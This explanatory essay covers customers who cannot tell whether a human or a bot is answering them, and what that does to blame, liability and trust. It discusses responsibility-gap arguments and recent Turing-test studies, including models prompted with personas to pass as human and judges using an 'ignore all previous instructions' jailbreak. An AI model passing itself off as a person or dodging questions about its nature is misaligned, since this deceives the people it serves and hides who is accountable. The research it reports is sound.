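# Human or Bot? How Not Knowing Affects Blame and Trust

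## The situation and the terms needed to describe it

People who contact a bank, a shop or a public office by chat, email or phone often cannot tell whether a person or an AI system is answering them. Researchers call this "identity ambiguity". It has grown with the use of bots, which are AI systems that converse or act where a human could. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the Commonwealth Bank's AI platform handles more than 2 million customer conversations a month, and Australia Post reports that self-service AI supported 55% of its customer enquiries in 2025. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 503 UK adults and found that 62.6% had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI.

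The uncertainty often does no harm, but it starts to matter when an answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose a customer buys a coat for $100 and asks in the shop's chat window how long she has to return it. "Sam" replies that she has sixty days. The limit is actually thirty, and when she sends the coat back on day 45, the shop refuses the refund. She saw only Sam's first name, friendly tone and wrong answer, so she can't tell whether Sam is a human or a bot. If Sam is a bot, the shop is its deployer, the firm that offers it to customers. The developer, which built the underlying model, is usually a different company.

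### Who Sam might be

Sam may be a bot that the customer takes for a person. An ABC Radio host in Brisbane made this mistake when a "real estate assistant" named Daniel rang shortly before a live broadcast. She took several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person, according to *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Someone in her position is also likely to assume that the caller has a boss, can be embarrassed and will remember the conversation tomorrow, and may have no grounds for these assumptions.

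Or Sam may be an employee whom the customer mistakes for a bot, an error called a false alarm. Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express at the outsourcing firm Concentrix, told Bloomberg that callers shout at her to put them through to a human. She coughs or giggles to show she is human, but many hang up anyway. A colleague estimated that callers ask him about once a week whether he is an AI, and one caller spent 20 minutes quizzing him about his hobbies. Landymore relays these accounts in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* and writes that callers are mistaken partly because employers require agents to follow a script word for word, which makes them sound like machines.

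A customer can also be aware that she does not know whether Sam is a human or a bot. She then has a guess ("probably a bot") rather than a false belief, and she can act on it by asking Sam, setting a small test, or looking up the returns policy herself.

Finally, Sam may be both human and bot. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) studied what they call hybrid service agents, in which a chatbot and human employees work behind a single interface. The chatbot answers common questions and passes the rest to staff, so a customer may deal with the bot, an employee or each in turn. The two are mixed more closely when an employee sends replies that an AI system has drafted. Software may have written the words "sixty days" and a person may have sent them, so "human or bot?" has no single right answer.

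Any of these situations can also differ in what the deployer wants. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues use purpose to classify the encounters that people described to them. In service automation, the bot is set up to serve the user's goals. In adversarial deception, such as a romance scam, the deployer profits from the user's mistake. In consensual immersion, such as an AI companion, the user knows at the start that the counterpart is artificial, though that awareness may fade. The coat example is service automation. The shop isn't trying to cheat anyone, so the example is a fair test of what the ambiguity does without fraud.

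### Explaining, taking the blame and paying

Accountability is an arrangement in which some party must explain an act, can be blamed for it and can be made to repair it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) models it as a relationship between an actor, who owes an explanation of its conduct, and a forum, which can question that explanation and judge it. The actor may then face consequences. Bovens insists on this possibility, because without it the actor is only providing information. He had European institutions in mind, but the model also fits the case of the coat. The customer is the forum, and the actor is whoever or whatever gave her the sixty-day figure. She may want an explanation, someone to blame, and her $100.

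An employee can explain the error, perhaps by saying that he misread the policy page or that a supervisor told him the limit had changed. If Sam is a bot, the customer can type the same question and will probably get a fluent reply, but the evidence of what caused the error is in records that the shop or its supplier holds: the bot's instructions, the documents loaded into it, and the chat log. She needs to ask the shop, but she will not think to do so if she believes that Sam is a person who can answer for himself. Jean Burgess of the ADM+S Centre notes that a deployer can instruct a voice bot to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to the sale, so even a direct question may go unanswered.

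Blame is the judgement that a party did wrong and deserves criticism for it. Of the three parts, it depends most on who acted. An employee who was careless deserves quite a different amount of blame from one who lied to end the chat quickly, or one who faithfully read out a page that nobody had updated. The amount depends on what the employee knew and intended, and philosophers dispute whether a bot has knowledge or intentions of the relevant sort. We could blame the people behind the bot instead, but in some cases none of them may meet the conditions for being responsible either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

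Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, and someone can be liable without deserving blame or deserve blame without being liable. The shop may owe the customer $100 even if the worst anyone there did was mistype a number, and an employee who lied to her may deserve harsh criticism even if his employer pays. Liability also depends less than blame does on whether Sam was a person or a bot. Bovens describes how courts and regulators often hold a large organisation to account for an outcome without establishing which official did what. Similarly, a customer can send her claim to the shop without knowing what Sam was, as long as she knows that Sam was acting for the shop. The target of an anonymous cold call may not know whom the caller is acting for. The shop still has to find out what Sam was, because it would retrain an employee but might try to recover the money from a software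 supplier.

Bovens observes that among ordinary citizens it is usually clear who must give an account. In organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which is known as the problem of many hands. The same problem arises with a bot, even though the exchange looks like a chat between two people. A developer trained the model, a supplier may have adapted it, someone at the shop wrote its instructions and someone else forgot to delete the old returns page. Bovens also considers the crude solution of holding any one member answerable for the whole organisation, but finds it hard to square with ordinary moral intuitions except in small bodies such as cabinets. Some callers seem to do this anyway. Lindsey says she gets abuse because callers had to deal with an AI before they reached her.

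### Trust calibration

Before the customer could blame anyone, she had to decide whether to believe Sam. The terms for describing that decision come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research and defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or a person, so the definition still applies when someone does not know which she is dealing with. The paper distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The two usually occur together, but a customer in a hurry may act on an answer she doubts.

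Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in an agent and what the agent can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the agent's capability. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, the person under-trusts the agent (Lee and See write "distrust"), as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation. Here, trust calibration means the match between how much someone relies on a counterpart and how reliable that counterpart is, because reliance is easier to observe than an attitude.

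Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, call the two errors automation bias, which is excessive confidence in automated recommendations, and algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes. They define appropriate reliance as taking good advice while remaining able to reject bad advice. Both terms for the errors apply when people know they are dealing with a machine. Identity ambiguity can cause the same errors in another way. A customer may have an accurate idea of how reliable employees and bots are and still misjudge Sam because she is wrong about which one Sam is.

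The group she places Sam in matters because she has little else to go on. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the agent has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why it is there). Someone who meets Sam once, for two minutes, has no record of performance, so she has to infer process and purpose from what she thinks Sam is.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose that human agents at the shop are right 90% of the time and the bot 60%, and that the chance of getting the bot is 40%. A customer who knows these figures but cannot tell who is answering should rely on the answer to this degree:

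0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

A customer who assumes they are dealing with a human relies on it at 0.90. The table gives the gap between reliance and true reliability for each of them, with a plus sign for over-trust and a minus sign for under-trust.

| Who is answering | True reliability | Gap if she assumes a human (0.90) | Gap if she relies at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (60% of chats) | 0.90 | 0 | −0.12 |
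| Bot (40% of chats) | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Average | 0.78 | +0.12 | 0 |

If she assumes Sam is human, her trust is too high by 0.12 on average. In any one conversation, it is exactly right if Sam is a person and too high by 0.30 if Sam is a bot.

Suppose a wrong answer costs her the $100, and checking the policy herself, which always settles the matter, takes $15 worth of her time. At 0.90 she expects to lose $10 by not checking, so she doesn't check, but her true expected loss is $22. The customer who relies at 0.78 expects to lose $22 by not checking, which is more than $15, and therefore checks.

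Relying at 0.78 is still a crude policy, as the last column shows. It is correct only because over-trust in the bot and under-trust in the employees cancel out. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and a constant 0.78 has no resolution. If the customer knew each time who was answering, she would check the bot's answers and accept the employees', at an average cost of $12 per question, which is $3 less than checking everything and $10 less than assuming a human. Lee and See use another term, temporal specificity, for how well trust keeps up with changes in capability from one moment to the next. This is hard with a hybrid service agent, because Sam's reliability can jump mid-chat when an employee takes over from the software, and the screen may look the same.

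The same analysis applies when bots are more reliable than people. Swapping the two reliabilities makes the human agents right 60% of the time and the bot 90%. With the chance of a bot still at 40%, calibrated reliance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. A customer who assumes Sam is human, and knows how often the human agents err, relies at 0.60. She under-trusts by 0.12 on average. When Sam is a bot, she under-trusts by 0.30 and spends $15 checking an answer with an expected loss of only $10. Beliefs about reliability can also be out of date, in which case two mistakes may cancel. Someone who still thinks people are right 90% of the time, and mistakes this better bot for a person, relies on it at exactly the right level.

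Which version of the example is more realistic depends on the bot, the question and the year. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people to recall a recent service episode. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of the requests and live agents about 79% to 87%, a wider gap than in the first version. These figures rely on memory and measure resolved requests, not correct answers. A bot that lacks the authority to issue a refund leaves the request unresolved even if everything it said was true. The paper dates from April 2025, and bots have improved so much since then that the second version is now plausible.

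The coat example leaves three questions open. The first is whom the customer blames (Sam, the shop, the developer or herself), and whether her answer changes once she learns or suspects that Sam is a bot. The second is how much people trust Sam when they don't know, and in particular whether their trust comes close to 0.78 or they settle on a guess and rely on it fully. The third is what changes with disclosure, which means telling a person that the counterpart is an AI system. Disclosure is worth $3 or $10 a question to the customer in the example, but she knows both reliabilities and acts on them. Other customers may respond to the word "bot" itself, whatever the quality of the answers (a label effect), or may not read the notice. A shop that has posted a notice may also point to it when it refuses the refund.

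## Arguments about who is responsible for what a machine says

Experiments can show whom the customer blames for the sixty-day answer, while philosophers ask whom she would be right to blame. Since 2004, some philosophers have argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody it is right to blame. They had lifts, robots and weapons in mind, so their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to a bot that misquotes a returns policy. The argument is also easy to confuse with a different problem, in which somebody is responsible but the customer can't find out who.

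### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced the term. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer and the operator of a learning machine can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
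3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so control, and therefore responsibility, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes neither is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

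Matthias thinks that learning machines make this exception common. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift changed its own settings after installation. It may also prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but Matthias replies that this statistical result doesn't rule out a particular error. The lift learns by trial and error while in service, so errors are part of how it works. If it uses a neural network, what it has learned is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and engineers can only test it and watch what it does. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

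Only part of this applies to Sam. A shop's bot typically runs on a model whose weights stay fixed between releases, so the shop usually can't argue that the bot changed after installation. But the weights are still unreadable, and no test covers every question a customer might ask. Responsibility then depends largely on what caused the error. If the bot repeated an old returns page that someone forgot to delete, that person was careless and could have prevented the error. If every document the shop loaded gives thirty days and the bot produced "sixty" anyway, nobody at the shop or the developer foresaw that sentence, and Matthias's argument might apply.

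### From war crimes to everyday anger

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he rules out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, they can't foresee the choices of a system that learns from experience, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer would be responsible for a stray artillery shell, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible for targets the weapon selected. He rules out the machine because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

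Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He argues that using such weapons is unethical because someone must be responsible for the deaths in a just war.

That conclusion depends on what armies owe to the people they kill, and a shop owes its customers less. Ruling out each candidate for responsibility is also less convincing in Sam's case. Sparrow's aircraft acts for reasons of its own, perhaps to avenge other robots. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that it was unpredictable, it would resemble long-range artillery, and whoever ordered its use would be responsible. A bot that occasionally produces a wrong number looks more like the artillery, so the shop would be responsible by Sparrow's own reasoning.

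Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, turned to more everyday uses of robots and separated compensation from punishment. He thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault (strict liability), make one party pay for what another did (vicarious liability), or compensate victims from an insurance fund. The retribution gap is harder to fill. People who are harmed look for a culpable wrongdoer, and Danaher cites psychological evidence that they want punishment to match what the wrongdoer deserves. But the robot lacks the mental capacities for guilt, its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it, and any remaining blame is slight and spread over a large team.

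On this view, repaying the customer's $100 is easier than finding someone who deserves her anger. But Danaher reserves retributive blame for intention, recklessness and gross negligence, so an employee who misremembered a deadline wouldn't deserve it either. The gap is therefore small in the coat example, and would be much larger if a bot's advice got someone killed.

Danaher also worries that people who want retribution but have no proper target for it may turn on a scapegoat. Companies may help them do it. Some studies suggest that people hold robots more responsible when the robots look human and explain less of what they are doing. A manufacturer could build such robots to draw blame away from itself. A chat window with a first name and a friendly tone could have the same effect, whether or not the shop intended it.

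### Blame that lands on the nearest human

The scapegoat may also be a real employee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

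One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had mostly monitored automated aircraft had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so high that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news outlets focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but objects that they took the blame for a failure whose causes included the design of the controls, their training and the sensors.

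Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* attributed the error to a computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had been studying the causes for months before the public heard of the accidents. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form right after a publicised failure, before anyone has had time to trace the causes.

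A customer complaint gets no news coverage, but the caller makes it before anyone has looked into the causes, and the first human she reaches seems able to fix the problem. This may be why Jessica Lindsey, the call-centre agent, gets abuse for the AI that answered before her. An employee who spends the day approving AI-drafted replies is in a similar position to a pilot who monitors an autopilot. If a customer mistakes a bot for a human, she blames an employee who doesn't exist, which harms no worker but protects the shop from blame just as well.

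### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that the people in charge do have control. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander controls an outcome if it would occur if she gave a certain order and would not occur if she didn't. Both must hold in all relevantly similar situations. The outcome can be broad, such as "either this happens or that happens". So a commander who cannot control which people a drone bombs may still control whether anyone is at risk of a wrongful bombing.

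Some invented numbers show how this applies to the shop. Suppose the bot answers 1,000 refund questions a month and gets the deadline wrong in 1% of them, each independently of the others. The chance that it misleads any particular customer is only 1%. The chance that it misleads at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

If the shop keeps the bot away from refund questions, there is no chance that it will mislead somebody about refunds. So whether the bot misleads somebody depends almost entirely on the shop's decision, even though nobody chose the particular customer or sentence. Matthias thinks statistical knowledge doesn't help settle who is responsible for a particular error, while Himmelreich thinks control over the risk is enough for some responsibility. Himmelreich's case is stronger for deployers, because a shop sets a policy for thousands of chats at once and can measure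 how often the answers are wrong.

However, control over a risk doesn't make it wrong to take it. If employees would have got 3% of the deadlines wrong, the bot spares about twenty customers a month from being misled, and the shop may deserve no criticism for the ten the bot still misleads. Himmelreich allows for this, saying that responsibility need not mean blameworthiness and may instead involve a duty to explain and perhaps to apologise.

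There are several kinds of responsibility, and one can be missing without the others. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* criticises uses of the term "responsibility gap" that don't distinguish between them, and places Matthias's argument under moral culpability, which concerns who deserves blame. There are at least three other gaps. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to one another why a system did what it did. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who use the system. In an active responsibility gap, designers and users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are not equipped or motivated to fulfil it.

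This division doesn't challenge any of Matthias's three premises, but it limits his conclusion to blame. It also shows how the shop could have one gap without another. The employee who forgot the old page may be plainly at fault while nobody on the staff can explain the bot's answer. Or the staff may be able to explain the answer completely from the logs and find that nobody did anything wrong.

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He rejects the assumption behind the control premise that responsibility is a fixed status, which someone either has or lacks before anyone complains. He sees it as a flexible process that can take in new technologies. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes one part of that process: people react to harm by demanding answers, and the demand helps to identify who is responsible.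 *Find the Gap* (2024) quotes Tigard's view that we often hold others to account because we want them to learn and the future to be better than the past. The paper agrees that AI systems are not moral agents and directs the demand for answers at the humans behind them.

This works well for a shop that can correct its bot after a complaint, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether anyone deserves criticism for what has already happened, which was Matthias's question.

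Other work, including *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, rejects the premise that a machine cannot be responsible. Even if this argument succeeds for some systems, it is of little practical use to the customer, because a blameworthy bot cannot pay her the $100 or change the returns policy.

Another proposal separates responsibility from control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. A shop manager could announce that the shop will take responsibility for anything Sam tells a customer. This settles who must explain and who must pay, but it is less clear that a person can deserve blame just by volunteering for it. Danaher raises a related doubt about making company executives answer for their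 robots as commanders answer for their troops. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for his troops' war crimes although he allegedly didn't know about them. Many people consider that verdict unjust. Danaher grants, however, that a rule announced in advance would be fairer and would make companies more careful.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, later accepted that responsibility gaps exist but questioned whether they are always bad. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious wrong, and it may be a relief to hand them to a machine if nobody then has to take the blame. The argument is hard to apply to returns policies, because the shop could have given the right date.

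### Nobody responsible, or nobody the customer can find

Sparrow objects to weapons that make it "typically impossible to identify or hold individuals responsible" for the deaths they cause. The phrase combines two conditions that can occur separately. A hit-and-run driver is responsible even if the police never discover who was driving. In Matthias's Mars vehicle example, everyone knows which technician was steering, but nobody is responsible.

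*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* distinguishes two questions about AI that remain open even if only humans can be responsible. One is whether some human always can be, and the other is which human is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry notes that complex technology makes it harder to identify who is responsible, which is a problem even when someone is.

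To find out which of these problems come from not knowing whether a speaker is human or a bot, suppose Sam goes further than quoting a deadline and promises the customer a full refund within sixty days. The customer relies on the promise, and on day 45 the shop refuses to pay.

If Sam is an employee, someone is responsible, unless the mistake was innocent and nobody could have prevented it. Sam could have looked up the limit, or a colleague could have corrected the page that misled him. The customer knows only a first name, but the shop can check who was on shift.

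If the customer knows Sam is a bot, she won't look for a careless person called Sam. If the error came from a forgotten page, one of many people at the shop or its supplier is at fault, and she will probably never learn who. If the bot made up the figure, there may be no person at fault, although the shop is still answerable for the risk it took. She doesn't need to know which happened before she complains, because either way she complains to the shop.

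Her uncertainty about what Sam is doesn't change who did what. Whether the page was out of date, for example, was settled before she began to wonder. Identity ambiguity therefore cannot by itself remove anyone's responsibility for a harm, but it does prevent her from finding the responsible party or knowing whether there is one. With the first set of figures from the earlier example, 100 chats produce an average of 22 wrong answers, 6 from employees and 16 from the bot. A customer who blames a careless employee called Sam for one of them therefore has a 73% chance of blaming someone who doesn't exist.

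In a hybrid service, the shop may also be unable to tell whether an employee or the software wrote a message, if the log doesn't record it. If nobody can reconstruct what happened, the customer is no better off than if nobody had been responsible. But someone decided what the log would record, and that person had the control that Matthias requires to hold someone responsible.

There is also no responsibility gap for the confusion, whatever we conclude about the promise. The shop chose to present the bot as "Sam" without a label, and it could foresee that some customers would take Sam for a person.

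The remedies differ accordingly. The customer can learn where to complain from a notice that Sam is an AI system, but the notice can't identify a wrongdoer if there wasn't one. Strict liability gets her the $100 even if nobody was at fault, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. If the shop honours whatever Sam promises, she gets her money in all three versions. A Canadian tribunal imposed much the same result on Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed a passenger. Under any of these remedies, the shop still needs good records to find out what to fix.

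### Counterfeit people

So far the trouble has begun with a false promise. If Sam is a bot that passes for a person but gives the right deadline and arranges the refund, it isn't obvious that anyone has grounds for complaint. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that such bots do damage anyway. His essay *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, 2023) argues that AI systems that pass for people threaten civilisation. *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demanding a law against creating them.

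Dennett's essay opens with counterfeit money, which societies have always treated as a very serious crime because it undermines trust. The comparison explains how harm can build up even when no single exchange has a victim. A forged banknote may pass through ten shops, each of which spends it at face value. But once people know that forgeries are in circulation, they have to check every note, and people with genuine money put up with the delay and suspicion. Similarly, each bot that passes for a person can serve its customer perfectly well and still give everyone a reason to doubt the next voice on the phone. Lindsey suffers this harm when callers hang up on her because they take her for an AI, though she had no part in the earlier calls.

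Dennett's larger fear is political. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and he expects the most powerful people, companies and governments to use counterfeit people to capture attention and exploit fears until citizens accept their own subjugation. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist.

A more damaging objection is that a correct answer, unlike a banknote, has the same value whoever issued it. A forged note is worthless however well it is printed, but a correct deadline is as useful to the customer from a bot as from an employee. If the bot and the employees are each right 90% of the time, a customer who can't tell them apart should rely on Sam at 0.90, and the ambiguity does not make her less accurate. In the earlier example, calibrated reliance fell to 0.78 only because the bot was less reliable than the employees. On this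 view, that is a reason to improve bad bots or keep them away from customers, and a ban on counterfeit people would also remove the good bots.

Dennett's side can answer that people want more than accuracy from one another. An employee who promises a refund gives the customer grounds to reproach him if it doesn't arrive, and he may go out of his way to make sure it does. When a bot passes for an employee, the customer wrongly thinks somebody has made this commitment. This is a good answer, but a deployer can remove much of its force by honouring the bot's promise, as a bank would by redeeming forged notes at face value. Dennett's argument is therefore fairly weak against a shop that honours its bot's promises, but much stronger against anonymous callers, romance scammers and operators of fake political supporters, whom nobody can find afterwards.

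## Imitation tests of whether people can tell

The coat example assumes that the customer can't tell whether Sam is a person, and Dennett's essay assumes that bots can pass for people. Researchers test these assumptions with versions of a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

### Turing's game

In Turing's game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, that both claim to be the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which witness is human. Turing wanted a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and philosophers still argue about whether the game is one. The test is relevant to the customer's problem because it measures whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing.

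Many researchers use a two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single witness and then says "human" or "machine". This is closer to the customer's situation, because she talks only to Sam. But the results are harder to interpret, because a judge who calls everyone human will pass every machine, however poor. With two witnesses, the same judge has to choose between them, and a machine that is indistinguishable from a person will be chosen as the human half the time. The judge can also compare the machine with an actual person, not just with her idea of one.

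ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, was an early sign of how easily people credit a machine with human qualities. It uses fixed rules to turn keywords in a message into a reply, yet some users felt that it understood them. From 1991, Hugh Loebner sponsored a regular contest in which chatbots competed to convince judges that they were human, but no entrant passed the full test.

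In the online game "Human or Not?", a two-party version launched in 2023, players chatted anonymously for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. More than 1.5 million people took part in the first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. They must therefore have done better than 68% with human partners, mistaking fewer than a third of them for bots.

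### The first machines to pass

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the first systems to pass the three-party version. They posted early results in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full paper in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a human and a machine side by side in an interface like a messaging app, and had five minutes to decide which was human. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so its speed would not reveal it. The median round had eight messages.

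A prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before a chat begins. Some models received only a minimal prompt, which contained recent news, the instructions that the human witnesses had seen, and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The "persona" prompt also gave the model the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

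| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human over the real person in almost three games out of four. Jones and Bergen think this happened because judges can only compare the witnesses with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit a judge's idea of a person better than some people do. The contest wasn't quite even, because nobody had told the human witnesses to play a character.

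Judges mistook ELIZA, a very weak opponent, for a human 23% of the time. Some were probably not paying attention. Others chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. Carelessness and wrong ideas about AI must also explain some of the errors with the better models, but not most of them, since the same pool of judges correctly identified ELIZA about three times in four.

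Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, even though its prompt still told it to pass for a human. A shop that only wants a helpful bot has no reason to give it that instruction, so its bot is probably easier to spot than GPT-4.5 was in these games. A name like Sam and a chatty tone would give the bot a partial persona.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games. This is lower than GPT-4.5's score, but the drop could come from the change of model as easily as from the extra time. LLaMa and ELIZA are better guides to the effect of time because they were in both studies. Among Prolific participants, judges picked LLaMa as the human in 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games, and ELIZA in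 27% and 17%. Longer chats may help judges a little, but differences of this size could be chance. In the longer games, judges who exchanged more messages did no better than those who exchanged fewer.

### Which questions and cues worked

Judges made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined judges would, in only 12%.

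Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because a model's training text is full of both. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions (like "ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with, so it isn't clear that the tricks themselves helped.

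When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. They were more accurate when they cited how directly the witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. A witness who can't answer a question that any AI could answer is probably a person. This cue is awkward in customer service, because employees seem most human when they can't help the customer.

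Some cues lead judges to the wrong answer more often than the right one. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, a language whose everyday spoken form differs markedly from its formal one. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human at some point. Of their 23 judgements on this basis, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or used what they knew about language models' weaknesses.

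People struggle to identify AI writing partly because the cues they use go out of date. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave 3,824 people a short story and two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Each participant made a single choice. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's and differed mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but judges still relied heavily on length. Their scores correspond to a fall from roughly 75% correct with GPT-4 to 65% with GPT-5 when picking out the AI's answer, and from roughly 71% to 55% when picking out the person's.

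Zhao and colleagues suggest that a judge might fail either because the text contains no trace of its source or because the judge misses the traces. Their evidence favours the second explanation, since a simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source in 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs.

Detection software also outperforms people on live chats. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked out the human witness in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. Its accuracy fell to 77% when it had to classify one conversation at a time, which is the task a customer faces. It also did poorly against ELIZA (59%), whose replies lack the statistical patterns of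 a language model.

### Why other tests came out differently

Judges in some other tests did much better. Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. All but one of their participants correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), listeners to spoken conversations were right 73% of the time. But the Finnish judges did no better than guessing. Of their 36 final verdicts, 17 were right (47%), 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

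The Finnish result surprised Segersven and Henttonen, who had predicted that the model would fail because it had less Finnish text to learn from. But with only 36 games, the study could have missed a real ability among the judges, since the results are compatible with judges who are right two times in three.

Time limits don't explain the disagreement well. The Finnish games had no limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, yet the model passed. But in that time the judges asked only about five questions each on average, and they were also answering another judge's questions.

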